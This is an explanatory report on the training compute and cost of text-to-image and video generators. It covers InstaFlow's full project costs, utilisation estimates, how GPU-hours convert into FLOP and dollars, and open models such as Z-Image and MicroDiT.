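Training InstaFlow and its teacher, Stable Diffusion, took 6,450 A100-days in total, 97% of them for Stable Diffusion. Liu and colleagues trained InstaFlow on images generated by Stable Diffusion. They also started their own networks from its weights, because training was otherwise "unbearably slow".

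Stable Diffusion's text encoder comes from CLIP, a network that OpenAI had already trained to match pictures with captions, and InstaFlow reuses that encoder unchanged. The LPIPS loss depends on another pretrained network, AlexNet. The totals for StyleGAN-T and GigaGAN also leave out the training of their pretrained networks.

Inherited parts can make up most of a system. The main model in *Panoptic Scene Program Diffusion Transformer* runs as a pipeline with 13.4 billion weights, of which only about 1 billion belong to the trainable image generator. The rest includes text encoders and other networks that stayed fixed during training.

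A model's GPU-day figure can also leave out work from the same paper that the model depends on. The 39.6 A100-days for InstaFlow-1.7B exclude the 75.2 spent retraining its teacher and presumably the 16 spent generating noise-image pairs. Someone who wanted only this larger model would need about 131 A100-days for all three steps.

Some teams can't use an existing teacher, for example because they work with medical scans or because the licence rules out their project. They need the figure for the full chain, including inherited training. That figure is also the right one for asking whether a GAN or a distilled diffusion model needs less compute when no suitable teacher exists yet. The usual argument for leaving out inherited training is that the next user doesn't have to repeat it, but this applies only if that user can use the published model.

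Liu and colleagues call the pilot's 24.65 A100-days negligible beside the totals for Stable Diffusion, StyleGAN-T and GigaGAN. They explain that the pilot started from a public model, but they still compare the compute used to adapt a generator with the compute used to train one from scratch.

Adding up full-chain figures overstates the total compute when models share a teacher, because each figure includes the teacher's training. Suppose ten teams each distill Stable Diffusion for 199 A100-days. Training the teacher once and distilling it ten times takes about 8,240 A100-days, but the ten full-chain figures add up to about 64,500.

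### Experiments and failed runs

Researchers usually try several designs and settings before the final run. Liu's team published enough detail for readers to estimate much of this work.

The largest part was a grid search, which tests every combination of a few settings. The team wanted to give direct distillation, without reflow, the best possible chance. They tried three learning rates, which control the size of each weight update, and three strengths of weight decay, which keeps the weights small. The nine models took about 84 A100-days to train, or about 9.3 each. That total is 3.4 times the 24.65 A100-days quoted for the pilot, and it excludes the GPU time used to generate the pairs they trained on.

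Two-thirds of that time went into learning rates that were too low. The three models with the highest rate had FIDs of 44 to 46, those with the middle rate 135 to 139, and those with the lowest about 297. The team probably trained more than these nine models. They found that rates at least ten times higher made training unstable, so they must have tried some. They also list an FID of 40.9 for direct distillation, which is better than any score in the grid.

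The table gives the estimated GPU time for the paper's main experiments, calculated from the team's own rates. The estimate for the pilot runs with a doubled network is calculated as if they took as many iterations as the single network.

| Work | A100-days | In a published total? |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot with reflow | 25 | Yes |
| Grid search for direct distillation | 84 | No |
| Extra pairs for the grid search | 8–16 | No |
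| Second round of reflow, with distillation | 17 | No |
| Pilot distillation into a doubled network | about 35 | No |
| InstaFlow-0.9B | 199 | Yes |
| InstaFlow-1.7B, distillation only | 40 | Yes |
| Total | about 410 | |

The project therefore took at least twice the well-known figure of 199 A100-days. The estimate still excludes tests in which the team removed different blocks from the doubled network, and any failed runs they didn't mention.

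The grid search tested only direct distillation, so someone repeating the pilot can skip it. It still counts toward the compute used for the discovery, because the failure of direct distillation was the evidence that reflow was necessary. A team that applies the recipe to a different teacher may also need a new search, since a learning rate that works for one network can fail for another.

Leaving out experiments can also make a comparison unfair. If one team tries fifty settings and another tries two, their final runs may take the same number of GPU-days, but the first team had many more chances to find a good result.

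Few papers give a total for the whole project. *Panoptic Scene Program Diffusion Transformer* reports about 1.1 million H200-hours (45,800 H200-days), of which 720,000 hours went into the experiments in the main paper. The remaining 380,000 hours, 35% of the total, went into work that the main paper doesn't cover, including failed preliminary runs.

Neither number is the compute used to train the main model. The 0.72 million hours also cover comparison models, two other model sizes and ablations (versions with one component removed). The main model trained on 64 H200s for 1.2 million iterations, but the paper doesn't give the number of days, so readers can't calculate the model's GPU-days.

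The project total of 1.1 million GPU-hours is also hard to check, because it is a round number and the author doesn't explain how the hours were counted. It is equivalent to running the 128 GPUs of the largest run continuously for almost a year.

Records from a computing cluster are more reliable. *Unmentioned Checklist Findings Change How Reinforcement Learning Appears to Improve Chest Radiograph* (2026), a study on checking X-ray reports with AI, takes its hours from the cluster's job accounting, which includes every allocated GPU. Three repeated training runs took 44.8 GPU-hours on A6000s, a test of learning rates took 23.5, and the pilots before that test took 48.4. Together with all other runs and checks up to a cut-off date, the total on that cluster was 279.6 A6000-hours, more than six times the figure for the three training runs. The study also used smaller amounts of time on four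 other types of GPU.

No standard factor converts the GPU-days of a final run into the GPU-days of a whole project. The ratio depends on how much experimenting the researchers had to do and which runs they treat as the main result.

### Use after training

Training figures stop when the model is finished, but people may then generate millions of images with it. Extra training can reduce total compute if it makes each image faster to generate. The number of images needed to repay it is

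$$M=\frac{86{,}400\times C}{t_{\text{old}}-t_{\text{new}}}$$

where $C$ is the extra training in GPU-days and each $t$ is the time per image, in seconds, on the same type of chip. This formula gives the 22 million images mentioned earlier for InstaFlow, which saves 0.79 seconds per image.

The 6,250 A100-days for Stable Diffusion don't belong in this calculation, because both options depend on that model. A team deciding whether to start a similar project should include the experiments, which would roughly double the break-even point. The calculation also treats the two models' images as equally useful, although InstaFlow's have a worse FID.

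The break-even point depends on how people run the models. InstaFlow saves 0.79 seconds per image when images are made one at a time, but batches of 16 roughly halve Stable Diffusion's time per image. If batching speeds up InstaFlow by the same factor, the saving is also halved and the break-even point rises to about 44 million images. Compared with the slower set-up timed in the GigaGAN paper, which took 2.9 seconds per image, InstaFlow would break even after about 6 million images.

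Distillation also speeds up only sampling, by reducing the number of steps. Encoding the prompt still takes 0.01 seconds and turning the latent into a picture takes 0.04, which together make up more than half of InstaFlow's 0.09 seconds.

A model that takes less compute to train may use more in total once it has generated enough images. On its own, InstaFlow-1.7B would take about 68 fewer A100-days to train than InstaFlow-0.9B, but it takes 0.12 seconds to generate an image, compared with 0.09 for the smaller model. After roughly 200 million images, the smaller model would have used less compute in total.

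*How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (November 2026) compares extra training by reinforcement learning (RL) with best-of-N sampling. In RL, an image generator makes pictures, a program scores them, and the generator is updated to make high-scoring pictures more likely. In best-of-N sampling, the unchanged generator makes N images per prompt and another model picks the best one.

The study compared the two approaches using Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. One image takes 1.75 seconds on an A100, and the picking model adds 0.04 seconds per image. Making 16 images and choosing one therefore takes 28.7 seconds, compared with 1.75 for a single image from the RL-trained model. For every 1,000 GPU-hours of RL training, the break-even point is

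$$\frac{3{,}600\times1{,}000}{28.7-1.75}\approx 134{,}000\ \text{prompts}$$

The RL-trained model took about 2,000 GPU-hours, which raises the number to 267,000. The 2,000-hour figure comes from a comment by the code's owner, not from a log. It is also for A800s, a variant of the A100 that the study treats as equal to the original.

The break-even point is much lower than InstaFlow's, mainly because RL saves 27 seconds per prompt, while InstaFlow saves less than one second per image.

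How one RL image compares with the best of 16 ordinary images depends on the prompt. Across 398 prompts, people judged the RL image correct for 75.9% and the best-of-16 image correct for 70.4%. The difference came from prompts that specify a position, such as one object to the left of another. For these, people found a correct picture among eight ordinary images 52% of the time, while a single RL image was correct 92% of the time. Generating more images is a poor substitute for training for these prompts, so a break-even point based on compute alone means little.

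RL is much harder to justify for the other four-fifths of the prompts. A person looking through three ordinary images found a correct one about as often as a single RL image was correct. If three images are enough, generating fewer images with RL makes up for 1,000 GPU-hours of training only after about a million prompts, not counting the time the person spends choosing.

### What conferences ask researchers to disclose

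NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, asks authors to complete a checklist. According to the copy in *Panoptic Scene Program Diffusion Transformer*, they should report the type of chip, the compute for each experimental run and an estimate of the total. They should also disclose whether the full project needed more compute than the reported experiments, for example because of failed runs.

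Even with the checklist, readers may not be able to calculate GPU-days. That paper answers "Yes" to the compute question but doesn't give the duration or GPU-hours of any single training run.

In 2026, CVPR, a major computer vision conference, tried out a compute reporting form that authors had to submit with every paper. The form required them to list their hardware, including the type and number of GPUs, but reporting the compute for the main result or the whole project was optional. CVPR later clarified that authors could give estimates or explain why they weren't sharing data.

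The optional part of the CVPR (2026) form is a useful template. Authors are asked to divide their total development time among training from scratch, fine-tuning, distillation, searches for good settings, ablations, development that only runs existing models, and failed experiments. They can also give the number of settings they tested.

The form combines GPU and CPU hours in one total, although a CPU (a computer's general-purpose processor) does far less of this work per hour. It also has no field for the compute used to train existing models that a project builds on.

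One copy of the form, attached to a workshop paper, lists a single A100 and leaves every compute-cost field blank. Even complete forms are of little use for comparing papers, because CVPR planned to publish only aggregate results and to delete the links between forms and papers six months after the conference.

mlhonk (2026), in *61. CVPR 2026 Recap*, a newsletter post by someone who attended, reports that papers from teams with more GPUs were more likely to be accepted. The post's explanation is that more GPUs allow more experiments, which improves the chance of finding something that works. If so, the experiments missing from most GPU-day figures matter a great deal to a paper's success. But the correlation could have other causes, such as larger or more experienced teams.

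Total GPU time is hard to reconstruct later if a paper doesn't report it. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) examined 240 papers on language processing that reported GPU use. Some gave running times, while others gave the number of runs or the amount of text processed. The study generally couldn't convert these figures into GPU-hours without further assumptions, so it compared the type and number of GPUs instead.

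A complete disclosure would list each kind of compute separately, so that readers can add up the parts that fit their question. Most of the entries for InstaFlow-0.9B can be filled in from its paper and from the developers of Stable Diffusion:

| What to list | InstaFlow-0.9B |
|---|---|
| Inherited models and their training costs | Stable Diffusion 1.5: about 6,250 A100-days; CLIP text encoder and AlexNet: not given |
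| Data generation and preparation | 16 A100-days for noise-image pairs; other preparation not given |
| Training of the released model, and whether the figure is measured or estimated | 183 A100-days, apparently calculated from timed iterations |
| Other experiments and the number of settings tried | About 210 A100-days, including nine settings for direct distillation and the larger InstaFlow model |
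| Failed runs | Not given |
| Time per image, with chip and batch size | 0.09 seconds on an A100, one image at a time |

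## How are GPU-days turned into operations and dollars?

Researchers can estimate how many operations it took to train a model from the GPU time and the speed of the chips. They can also count the operations from the structure of the network and the number of training examples. They estimate the cost in dollars by multiplying GPU-hours by an hourly price.

### Estimating operations from GPU time

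With GPU time converted into seconds, the number of operations is

$$\text{FLOP}=\text{GPU-days}\times86{,}400\times P\times u$$

where $P$ is the chip's peak speed in FLOP/s and $u$ is the utilisation. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to how the group fills in its database of AI models, applies this method to ImageGPT, an image model that OpenAI released in 2020. OpenAI put the training time at roughly 2,500 V100-days. With a peak of 125 trillion FLOP/s and an assumed utilisation of 30%, this gives

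$$2{,}500\times86{,}400\times(125\times10^{12})\times0.3=8.1\times10^{21}\ \text{FLOP}$$

Epoch AI guessed that OpenAI trained in FP16, because a large company would probably have used the faster number format. If OpenAI had used FP32, the V100's lower peak speed in that format would reduce the estimate to about 1.0 × 10²¹ operations, an eighth as much.

The table applies the method to three image generators, using Epoch AI's default utilisations of 30% and 40%.

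| Model | A100-days | Assumed peak (trillion FLOP/s) | FLOP at 30% | FLOP at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | 6,250 | 312 (BF16) | 5.1 × 10²² | 6.7 × 10²² |
| GigaGAN | 4,783 | 156 (TF32) | 1.9 × 10²² | 2.6 × 10²² |
| InstaFlow-0.9B | 199 | 312 (BF16) | 1.6 × 10²¹ | 2.1 × 10²¹ |

The estimates for Stable Diffusion and InstaFlow assume BF16. If Stable Diffusion was trained in TF32, as GigaGAN was, its estimate would be half as large.

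### Counting the operations

The other method doesn't need to know anything about the chips:

$$\text{FLOP}=3\times F\times n$$

Here $F$ is the number of operations in one forward pass for one example, and $n$ is the number of training examples, counting repeats.

The factor is 3 because the backward pass takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass. For each layer, the backward pass calculates how the error changes with the layer's weights and how it changes with the layer's inputs. The second result is needed to do the same for the previous layer. Each calculation takes about as many operations as the layer's forward pass. Updating the weights adds little, because it happens only once per batch. A pretrained network that stays fixed and only prepares the inputs needs no backward pass, so its factor is 1.

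A layer that connects $N$ inputs to $M$ outputs has $N\times M$ weights and takes about $2NM$ operations, one multiplication and one addition per weight. A common shortcut is therefore to take $F$ as twice the number of weights. The shortcut fails for many image models because they use convolutional layers, which apply the same small filter of weights at every position in the image. Stable Diffusion's U-Net has 860 million weights, so the shortcut gives 1.7 billion operations per image, while the real number is about 400 times higher.

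For a convolutional layer with $D$ filters, each $K$ positions wide and high and covering $C$ channels, the correct formula is

$$F=2\times K^2\times C\times D\times H'\times W'$$

where $H'$ and $W'$ are the height and width of the output. Epoch AI's older guide has this formula in its table of layers, but its worked example squares the height and width of the image instead of the filter's. The example arrives at 1.0 × 10¹² operations for a layer that needs 1.6 × 10⁸, which is 6,400 times too many. The newer guide lists the incorrect version in its table.

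Software can count the operations, but its counts are sometimes wrong. Some programs count a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation, while chip makers count two, so mixing the two conventions halves the result. Other programs skip layers they don't recognise. *Mixture of Efficient Diffusion Experts Through Automatic Interval and Sub-Network Selection* (2024) traces one such error to a counter that ignored part of the attention layers, in which the network compares different parts of an image. Correcting the error raised the count for a latent diffusion model from the published 99.8 billion multiply-adds to 108.8 billion.

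### Checking the Stable Diffusion estimate

*BK-SDM* (2023), a paper on shrinking Stable Diffusion, gives 339 billion multiply-adds for one pass through the U-Net at 512 pixels, or 678 billion FLOP. CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card*, from the group that developed the model, gives the number of iterations for four released versions, two of which continue from the same earlier one. At a batch size of 2,048, training all four took about 0.49 billion images at 256 pixels and 2.31 billion at 512. A 256-pixel image has a quarter as many positions, so it needs about a quarter as many operations:

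$$3\times(678\times10^{9})\times\left(2.31+\tfrac{0.49}{4}\right)\times10^{9}\approx4.9\times10^{21}\ \text{FLOP}$$

This is only about a tenth of the lower hardware estimate, 5.1 × 10²².

Work outside the U-Net explains part of the gap. During training, a fixed encoder also compresses each image. *BK-SDM* doesn't list that encoder, but its figures imply about 2.5 trillion FLOP for the text encoder and the decoder that turns the compressed image back into a picture. If compressing an image and encoding its caption takes the same amount, the total rises to about 1.1 × 10²² FLOP. Missing attention operations could add more, but neither correction comes close to closing the gap.

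The most likely explanation is that the chips ran far below the assumed 30% of their peak. Liu and colleagues' benchmark for InstaFlow timed the same network at 400,000 training images per A100-day, which works out to 9.4 trillion FLOP/s, or 3% of the BF16 peak. At that rate, Stable Diffusion would take about 6,080 A100-days to train, close to the stated 6,250, if a 256-pixel image counts as a quarter of a 512-pixel one.

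Small batches may be one reason for the low speed, since CompVis gave each GPU only four images at a time, the same number as in the InstaFlow benchmark. Training in TF32 would be another. The network reached about 25% of the BF16 peak when Liu's team used it to generate noise-image pairs in batches of 16, so it isn't inherently slow.

Because of this difference, generating InstaFlow's 3.2 million pairs accounts for about 43% of the operations but only 8% of the GPU-days. Generation took about 1.1 × 10²⁰ FLOP, and training on about 70 million examples took 1.4 × 10²⁰, not counting the LPIPS loss.

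### Evidence on utilisation

PixArt-α shows how much better a team can do. Chen and colleagues trained a transformer with 611 million weights, which applies nearly all of them to every token. An image has 256 tokens at 256 pixels, 1,024 at 512 pixels and 4,096 at 1,024 pixels. Six operations per weight and token, added up over all five training stages, come to about 3.9 × 10²¹ FLOP. That is 23% of what the team's V100s could have done in 1,656 GPU-days at their 16-bit peak. (At the FP32 peak, they could have done only 2.3 × 10²¹, so the team must have used 16-bit numbers for at least most of the training.)

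| Model | FLOP from GPU time, at 30–40% | FLOP by counting | Implied utilisation of the 16-bit peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | 51–67 × 10²¹ | 5–11 × 10²¹ | 3–7% |
| InstaFlow-0.9B | 1.6–2.1 × 10²¹ | 0.25 × 10²¹ | 5% |
| PixArt-α | 5.2–6.9 × 10²¹ | 3.9 × 10²¹ | 23% |

PixArt-α used 12% as many A100-days as Stable Diffusion, but its diffusion network performed about 80% as many operations. Most of the reduction in GPU time therefore seems to come from keeping the chips busier, not from doing less arithmetic. PixArt-α's total is also lower because it excludes the work of preparing the latents and text features in advance.

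ADM's developers measured utilisation directly in 2021 by comparing their real training speed with the speed of a V100 running at its full 120 trillion FLOP/s. They put their plain code at 20–30%. Their detailed results for five ImageNet models are slightly lower:

| Model | Plain code | Optimised code |
|---|---|---|
| 64 pixels | 20% | 41% |
| 128 pixels | 18% | 38% |
| 256 pixels | 25% | 36% |
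| Enlarging from 64 to 256 pixels | 20% | 30% |
| Enlarging from 128 to 512 pixels | 24% | 29% |

Even these measurements depend on an automatic count of the operations, and Epoch AI warns that such counts can be very inaccurate.

Epoch AI's own tests of convolutional networks on single GPUs found utilisation of 30% to 75%. Its newer guide gives 30–50% as typical for large training runs on many chips. BLOOM, a language model from 2022, reached 48% on A100s. Those figures mostly come from teams that worked hard on speed. When Epoch AI asked a few PhD students how they trained their models, most said they made no active effort to optimise. Epoch AI cites an estimate of 10% utilisation for teams that don't optimise much.

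A faster number format doesn't guarantee faster training. *Stretching Each Dollar* tried 8-bit numbers on H100s, which doubles the peak speed, but saw no significant speedup. An estimate that assumes the usual 30% utilization would therefore give about twice as many operations with the 8-bit peak as with the 16-bit peak, even though the chips did the same work in about the same time.

Epoch AI prefers counting operations to the hardware method when a paper gives enough detail, because the hardware method usually requires an assumption about utilisation. It considers estimates based on GPU time accurate within a factor of three if utilisation is the only unknown. The error is probably larger for Stable Diffusion.

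### From GPU-hours to dollars

The Decoder's *Training cost for Stable Diffusion was just $600,000* cites Emad Mostaque, the founder of Stability AI, the company behind the model. He said training took 150,000 hours on 256 A100s, at a market price of $600,000, or $4 per GPU-hour. The hours are summed across the GPUs, so training would take about 24 days with all 256 running at once.

Chen and colleagues list the same model at $320,000, citing Microsoft's cloud prices from September 2023. Dividing their dollar figures by the GPU-hours shows which prices they used:

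| Model | A100-hours | Cost listed | Price per A100-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAPHAEL | 1,440,000 | $3,080,000 | $2.14 |
| DALL·E 2 | 1,000,000 | $2,140,000 | $2.14 |
| Imagen | 171,000 | $366,000 | $2.14 |
| Stable Diffusion | 150,000 | $320,000 | $2.13 |
| GigaGAN | 115,000 | $245,000 | $2.13 |
| PixArt-α | 18,100 | $28,400 | $1.57 |

The PixArt-α team priced its own model's GPU time about a quarter lower than that of the other models, possibly because PixArt-α trained on V100s. If so, its $28,400 cost works out to about $0.71 per V100-hour. At the price used for the other models, PixArt-α would cost about $38,600, or 12% of Stable Diffusion's cost instead of 9%. The $28,400 estimate also leaves out writing the captions, which took 64 V100s about a day and would add about $1,100.

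DALL·E 2's cost is much less certain than it appears in the table. In July 2022, Mostaque, the head of a rival company, wrote on Twitter that the model "is probably 1m A100 hours". Chen's figure probably comes from this guess.

Prices for the A100 have varied widely even within a few years. *Stretching Each Dollar* uses $1.50 an hour, which would bring Stable Diffusion's training cost down to $225,000. It prices a machine with eight H100s at $30 an hour, or $3.75 per GPU, so an hour on one H100 costs as much as 2.5 hours on an A100. The paper also reports elapsed time because GPU prices fluctuate.

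If an H100 counts as 1.67 to 3.17 A100s, Stable Diffusion's training would take 47,000 to 90,000 H100-hours. At $2.89 an hour, the 2026 price in *Asuka-FM*, that would cost about $137,000 to $259,000. This is less than half of Mostaque's figure for the same model and code.

Better code could save even more than a lower GPU price. Utilisation was at least three times as high for PixArt-α as for Stable Diffusion, while the highest A100 price here, $4, is 2.7 times the lowest.

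### Renting and owning

A company that owns its GPUs doesn't pay the rental price. In *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimated what ownership costs by asking how much value the hardware loses during training:

$$\text{hardware cost}\approx V\times\frac{\text{GPU-hours}}{8{,}760}\times0.32$$

$V$ is the value of one GPU at the start of training, including its share of the server and network, and 8,760 is the number of hours in a year. The factor of 0.32 reflects how quickly newer chips make older ones less valuable. A GPU that is a year old when training starts is worth about 72% of its purchase price.

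Cottier's team lists the A100 at $15,000 in 2020. Multiplying by 1.66 for the rest of the server and by 1.23 for the network brings this to about $30,600. If bought when the A100 first shipped, this hardware would have been worth about $17,000 by the time Stable Diffusion's training began, probably in mid-2022. The formula then gives $0.63 per GPU-hour, or about $95,000 for 150,000 GPU-hours. Electricity would add roughly a tenth.

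This is less than a sixth of Mostaque's market price, but it isn't what Stability AI paid. The model card names Amazon's cloud service as the provider, so the actual cost depended on a rental contract. The formula includes only the hours a project uses. If an owner's GPUs are idle half the time, each useful hour costs twice as much. Owning also requires far more money upfront, since 256 A100s with servers and networking would have cost about $7.8 million in 2020.

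For the largest AI models, cost estimates based on rental prices were on average about twice as high as those based on owning the hardware. Cottier and colleagues prefer the ownership method for these models because the developers usually own their hardware or have private agreements. They also asked several cloud providers for quotes and found that negotiated prices can be substantially lower than listed ones. For this reason, they used the listed price for a three-year commitment by default, even for shorter projects.

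The team could check its estimates against only two language models. For BLOOM, a share of the project's budget suggests a cost of about $1.2 million, compared with estimates of $2 million for renting and $0.8 million for owning. For OPT-175B, Meta's training log implies a cost of $1.98 million, compared with estimates of $1.5 million for renting and $0.7 million for owning. The ownership estimate was closer for BLOOM and the rental estimate was closer for OPT-175B, so neither method is reliable for a single model.

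Both methods also cover only the final training run. To include experiments and failed attempts, Cottier's team multiplied the compute by a factor between 1.2 and 4, with a median of 2.2. The InstaFlow project used about 410 A100-days, compared with 199 for its main model, a ratio within that range. A price based on GPU-hours also leaves out salaries and company shares for research staff, which made up 29–49% of the total development cost of the four large models the team studied in detail.

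## How much compute do today's leading image and video generators need?

Four strong open image generators from 2025 and 2026 took the equivalent of about 2,600 to 41,000 A100-days to train, compared with 6,250 for Stable Diffusion in 2022. At the low end, one team trained a basic text-to-image model on a single gaming card in a week. Outsiders have very little data for estimating the training compute of the leading closed generators.

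### Open models with published costs

*Z-Image* (2025), the technical report on an image generator with 6 billion weights from the Chinese company Alibaba, divides training into three stages. Training on small images took 147,500 GPU-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips. Adding larger images and image editing took another 142,500 hours. Post-training, which refines the model on selected images and human preferences, took 24,000 hours. The total is 314,000 hours, or $628,000 at $2 an hour.

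A later paper by some of the same developers makes it possible to check part of this. *An Empirical Study of Training Pixel-Space Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* used Z-Image's data and training set-up, with more than 20 billion pairs of images and captions. An image 256 pixels wide has 256 tokens, so training 6 billion weights on 20 billion such images takes

$$6\times(6\times10^{9})\times256\times(20\times10^{9})\approx1.8\times10^{23}\ \text{operations}$$

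That is 35% of what the H800s could do at peak speed in 147,500 hours, which is a normal utilisation rate. The check leaves out text tokens and assumes that nearly all the pairs belonged to the small-image stage.

*Lens* (2026), from Microsoft, reports 192,000 A100-hours for a model with 3.8 billion weights. The team attributes the low compute use partly to detailed captions, which average 109 words, and partly to a better image encoder and a stronger language model for reading prompts. All three depend on previously trained models. The 192,000 hours exclude the work of captioning 800 million images, which was done by OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

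*SeFi-Image* (2026) reports 125,000 GPU-hours on A800s, a version of the A100 with slower links, for a model with 5 billion weights. The model represents each image by two latents, one from a pretrained vision network that captures the objects and layout, and one that holds the fine detail. It removes noise from the layout slightly earlier, so it always has a cleaner layout to guide the detail. In smaller tests, a model with 2 billion weights trained this way beat a model with 4 billion weights trained without this method.

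The published schedule for SeFi-Image adds up to about 520 million training examples, so training used most of its 478 million pre-training images only about once. The Z-Image set-up used about 40 times as many examples, but the difference in GPU time is much smaller, partly because more than half of SeFi-Image's examples were at least 512 pixels wide.

In *i1*, Zeng, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 3 billion weights at Princeton University, using only public images. *Asuka-FM* lists that model's final training run at 90,600 hours on Google's TPU v5p chips, based on 128 chips running for 29.5 days on a "v5p-128" system. The correct figure is probably 45,300 chip-hours, because the 128 refers to processor cores and each v5p chip has two.

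Zeng's team had already used more than 700,000 chip-hours on the newer TPU v6e for over 300 experiments, roughly 8 to 15 times as many as the final run used.

The only video model in the table is Open-Sora 2.0, an open generator with 11 billion weights that HPC-AI Tech released in 2025. The last column converts hours into A100-days, using memory bandwidth for the lower number and peak speed for the higher one.

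| Model | Chip-hours | What the figure covers | A100-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z-Image | 314,000 on H800s | Pre-training, including image editing, and post-training | 22,000–41,000 |
| Lens | 192,000 on A100s | Training without captioning | 8,000 |
| SeFi-Image | 125,000 on A800s | Training of the largest of three versions | 5,200 |
| i1 | 45,300 or 90,600 on TPU v5ps | Final run, without the experiments | 2,600–5,600 |
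| Open-Sora 2.0 (video) | 99,800 on H200s | Three stages, starting from an existing image model | 10,000–13,000 |

Comparisons between these models depend on how GPU-days are converted between GPU types. *Lens* estimates that its model took 19.3% of Z-Image's compute, based on the GPUs' peak speeds. Using memory bandwidth instead gives about 37%. Z-Image's total also includes training for image editing, which Lens didn't have.

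The newer image models match or beat Z-Image on GenEval, a common test. A program checks whether images generated from 553 prompts, such as "two red apples", show the right objects in the right number, colour and position. Z-Image and i1 both score 0.84, SeFi-Image scores 0.88 and Lens 0.93. But Z-Image beats i1 on the other four tests that Zeng and colleagues used. On one of them, DPG-Bench, which has long prompts, Z-Image scores 88.1, SeFi-Image 87.3 and i1 86.7.

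A model that matches Z-Image's GenEval score with a fraction of the GPU time isn't necessarily as good a generator, because GenEval doesn't measure how good the pictures look and developers can train for it. Zeng and colleagues warn that many teams fine-tune on a set of 60,000 examples that raises GenEval scores but not scores on other tests. They also write that their own model's images are "noticeably inferior in overall visual quality" to those of the leading open models.

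### Why video takes more compute

A five-second clip at 24 frames per second has 120 frames. Even if an encoder merges every four frames into one, the model has to process 30 times as many tokens as for a single image of the same size. The compute for attention grows even faster, because the network compares each token with every other one in the clip.

Open-Sora 2.0 kept its cost down by training mostly on low-resolution clips. The two stages at 256 pixels took 2,624 H200-days, and the final stage at 768 pixels took 1,536. At $2 per GPU-hour, the total of 4,160 H200-days cost about $200,000. This covers turning an image model into a video model, but not training FLUX.1, the image generator that supplied the starting weights.

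### Closed models

*Z-Image* calls closed generators such as Google's Nano Banana Pro and ByteDance's Seedream 4.0 "black boxes". The comparison tables in *Lens* and *i1* give a size for every open model but none for the commercial ones, including OpenAI's GPT Image 1. Without the number of weights, training examples or GPU-hours, an outsider can only guess, as Mostaque did when he put DALL·E 2 at a million A100-hours.

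Some developers release a model's weights without publishing how much compute they used to train it. *Asuka-FM* lists Stable Diffusion 3 Medium at more than 50,000 H100-hours and FLUX.1 at more than 100,000. Its table supports these figures only by noting that each model took "weeks" on a group of H100s, so they are also rough guesses.

An estimate of training compute based on a model's size alone could be wrong by a factor of five or more. Qwen-Image, another Alibaba model, has 20 billion weights. If it processed as many tokens as Z-Image at the same utilisation, it would have taken 3.3 times as much compute, or 73,000 to 138,000 A100-days. But SeFi-Image has nearly as many weights as Z-Image and took an eighth to a quarter as many A100-days.

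### How to train an image generator for $1,890

*Stretching Each Dollar* describes the best-known low-cost run. The team trained MicroDiT, a model with 1.16 billion weights, in 2.6 days on eight H100s. That is 21 H100-days, or about 52 A100-days, since the team found H100s to be 2.5 times as fast as A100s. The model's FID on COCO is 12.7.

MicroDiT is a transformer, so it splits each image into patches. The compute for training is roughly proportional to

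$$\text{training examples}\times\text{weights}\times\text{patches per image}$$

A 256-pixel image has 256 patches. The team hid a random 75% of them during most of training, which left 64 for the main network to process. The loss was calculated only on those 64.

Hiding patches at the start removes most of the picture before the network can learn from it. So before hiding any, the team passed all the patches through a small extra network, the patch-mixer, which has about 13% as many weights as the main one. The patch-mixer lets each patch pick up information about the others, so the quarter that remains still carries some information about the whole image. Training at each image size ends with a short stage that uses all the patches, because users will want complete images.

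A test with a small model shows how much the patch-mixer helps. With 75% of patches hidden, the score was 16.5 without a patch-mixer and 5.03 with one, compared with 3.79 when the model saw every patch. Lower is better. (The text calls these FID scores, but a table in the same paper lists 5.03 under a variant of FID that uses CLIP instead of Inception-V3.)

The team compared masking with training a smaller network for the same number of operations. At a masking ratio of 75%, masking gave slightly better results, with an FID of 6.96 compared with 7.09, but at 87.5% the smaller network was better.

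Masking 75% of the patches doesn't reduce the compute by 75%, because the patch-mixer still processes all of them. The paper's totals for each stage show the actual saving:

| Image width in pixels | Operations per iteration, all patches | Operations per iteration, 75% masked | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 1.5 × 10¹⁵ | 0.6 × 10¹⁵ | 2.6 times |
| 512 | 7.0 × 10¹⁵ | 2.4 × 10¹⁵ | 2.9 times |

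Training took 3.45 × 10²⁰ operations in total. Using all the patches in every iteration would have taken about 8.1 × 10²⁰, so masking reduced the total by a factor of 2.3.

### What the 118-fold saving compares

*Stretching Each Dollar* claims that MicroDiT cost 118 times less to train than Stable Diffusion 1.5. The comparison assumes that Stable Diffusion 1.5 took 6,250 A100-days, or $225,000 at $1.50 per GPU-hour.

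The paper sets the H100 price at 2.5 times the A100 price to match the speedup, so the 118 is a ratio of GPU time and would be the same at $4 per A100-hour. Dividing Mostaque's $600,000 by $1,890 would give a ratio of 317, but only because the two totals use different prices.

Most of MicroDiT's 118-fold saving over Stable Diffusion comes from sources other than masking. By direct count, Stable Diffusion took about 14 to 32 times as many operations, partly because it processed 3.16 billion training examples, compared with MicroDiT's 690 million. The rest of the saving comes from using the chips better. MicroDiT's operations amount to about 24% of what A100s could do at peak in 52 GPU-days, while Stable Diffusion reached 3–7% of peak.

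MicroDiT and Stable Diffusion are similar in quality by the paper's own measurements. MicroDiT has a slightly worse FID (12.66 compared with 11.18) and a slightly better GenEval score (0.46 compared with 0.43). Both models have trouble placing objects and can't reliably write even simple words.

Low-cost training also favours different designs from large-scale training. Many recent large generators preserve more detail by using latents with 16 numbers per position instead of four. When the team tried 16 with the same compute, the GenEval score fell from 0.46 to 0.40, probably because richer latents take longer to learn.

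### What the synthetic images add

About 15 million of MicroDiT's 37 million training images came from other generators. Midjourney made 4.2 million, and Stable Diffusion made most of the other 10.7 million. At InstaFlow's rate of 200,000 images per A100-day, generating those 10.7 million would take about 54 A100-days, roughly as much compute as MicroDiT's entire training. MicroDiT's $1,890 cost figure excludes both generating the images and training the generators.

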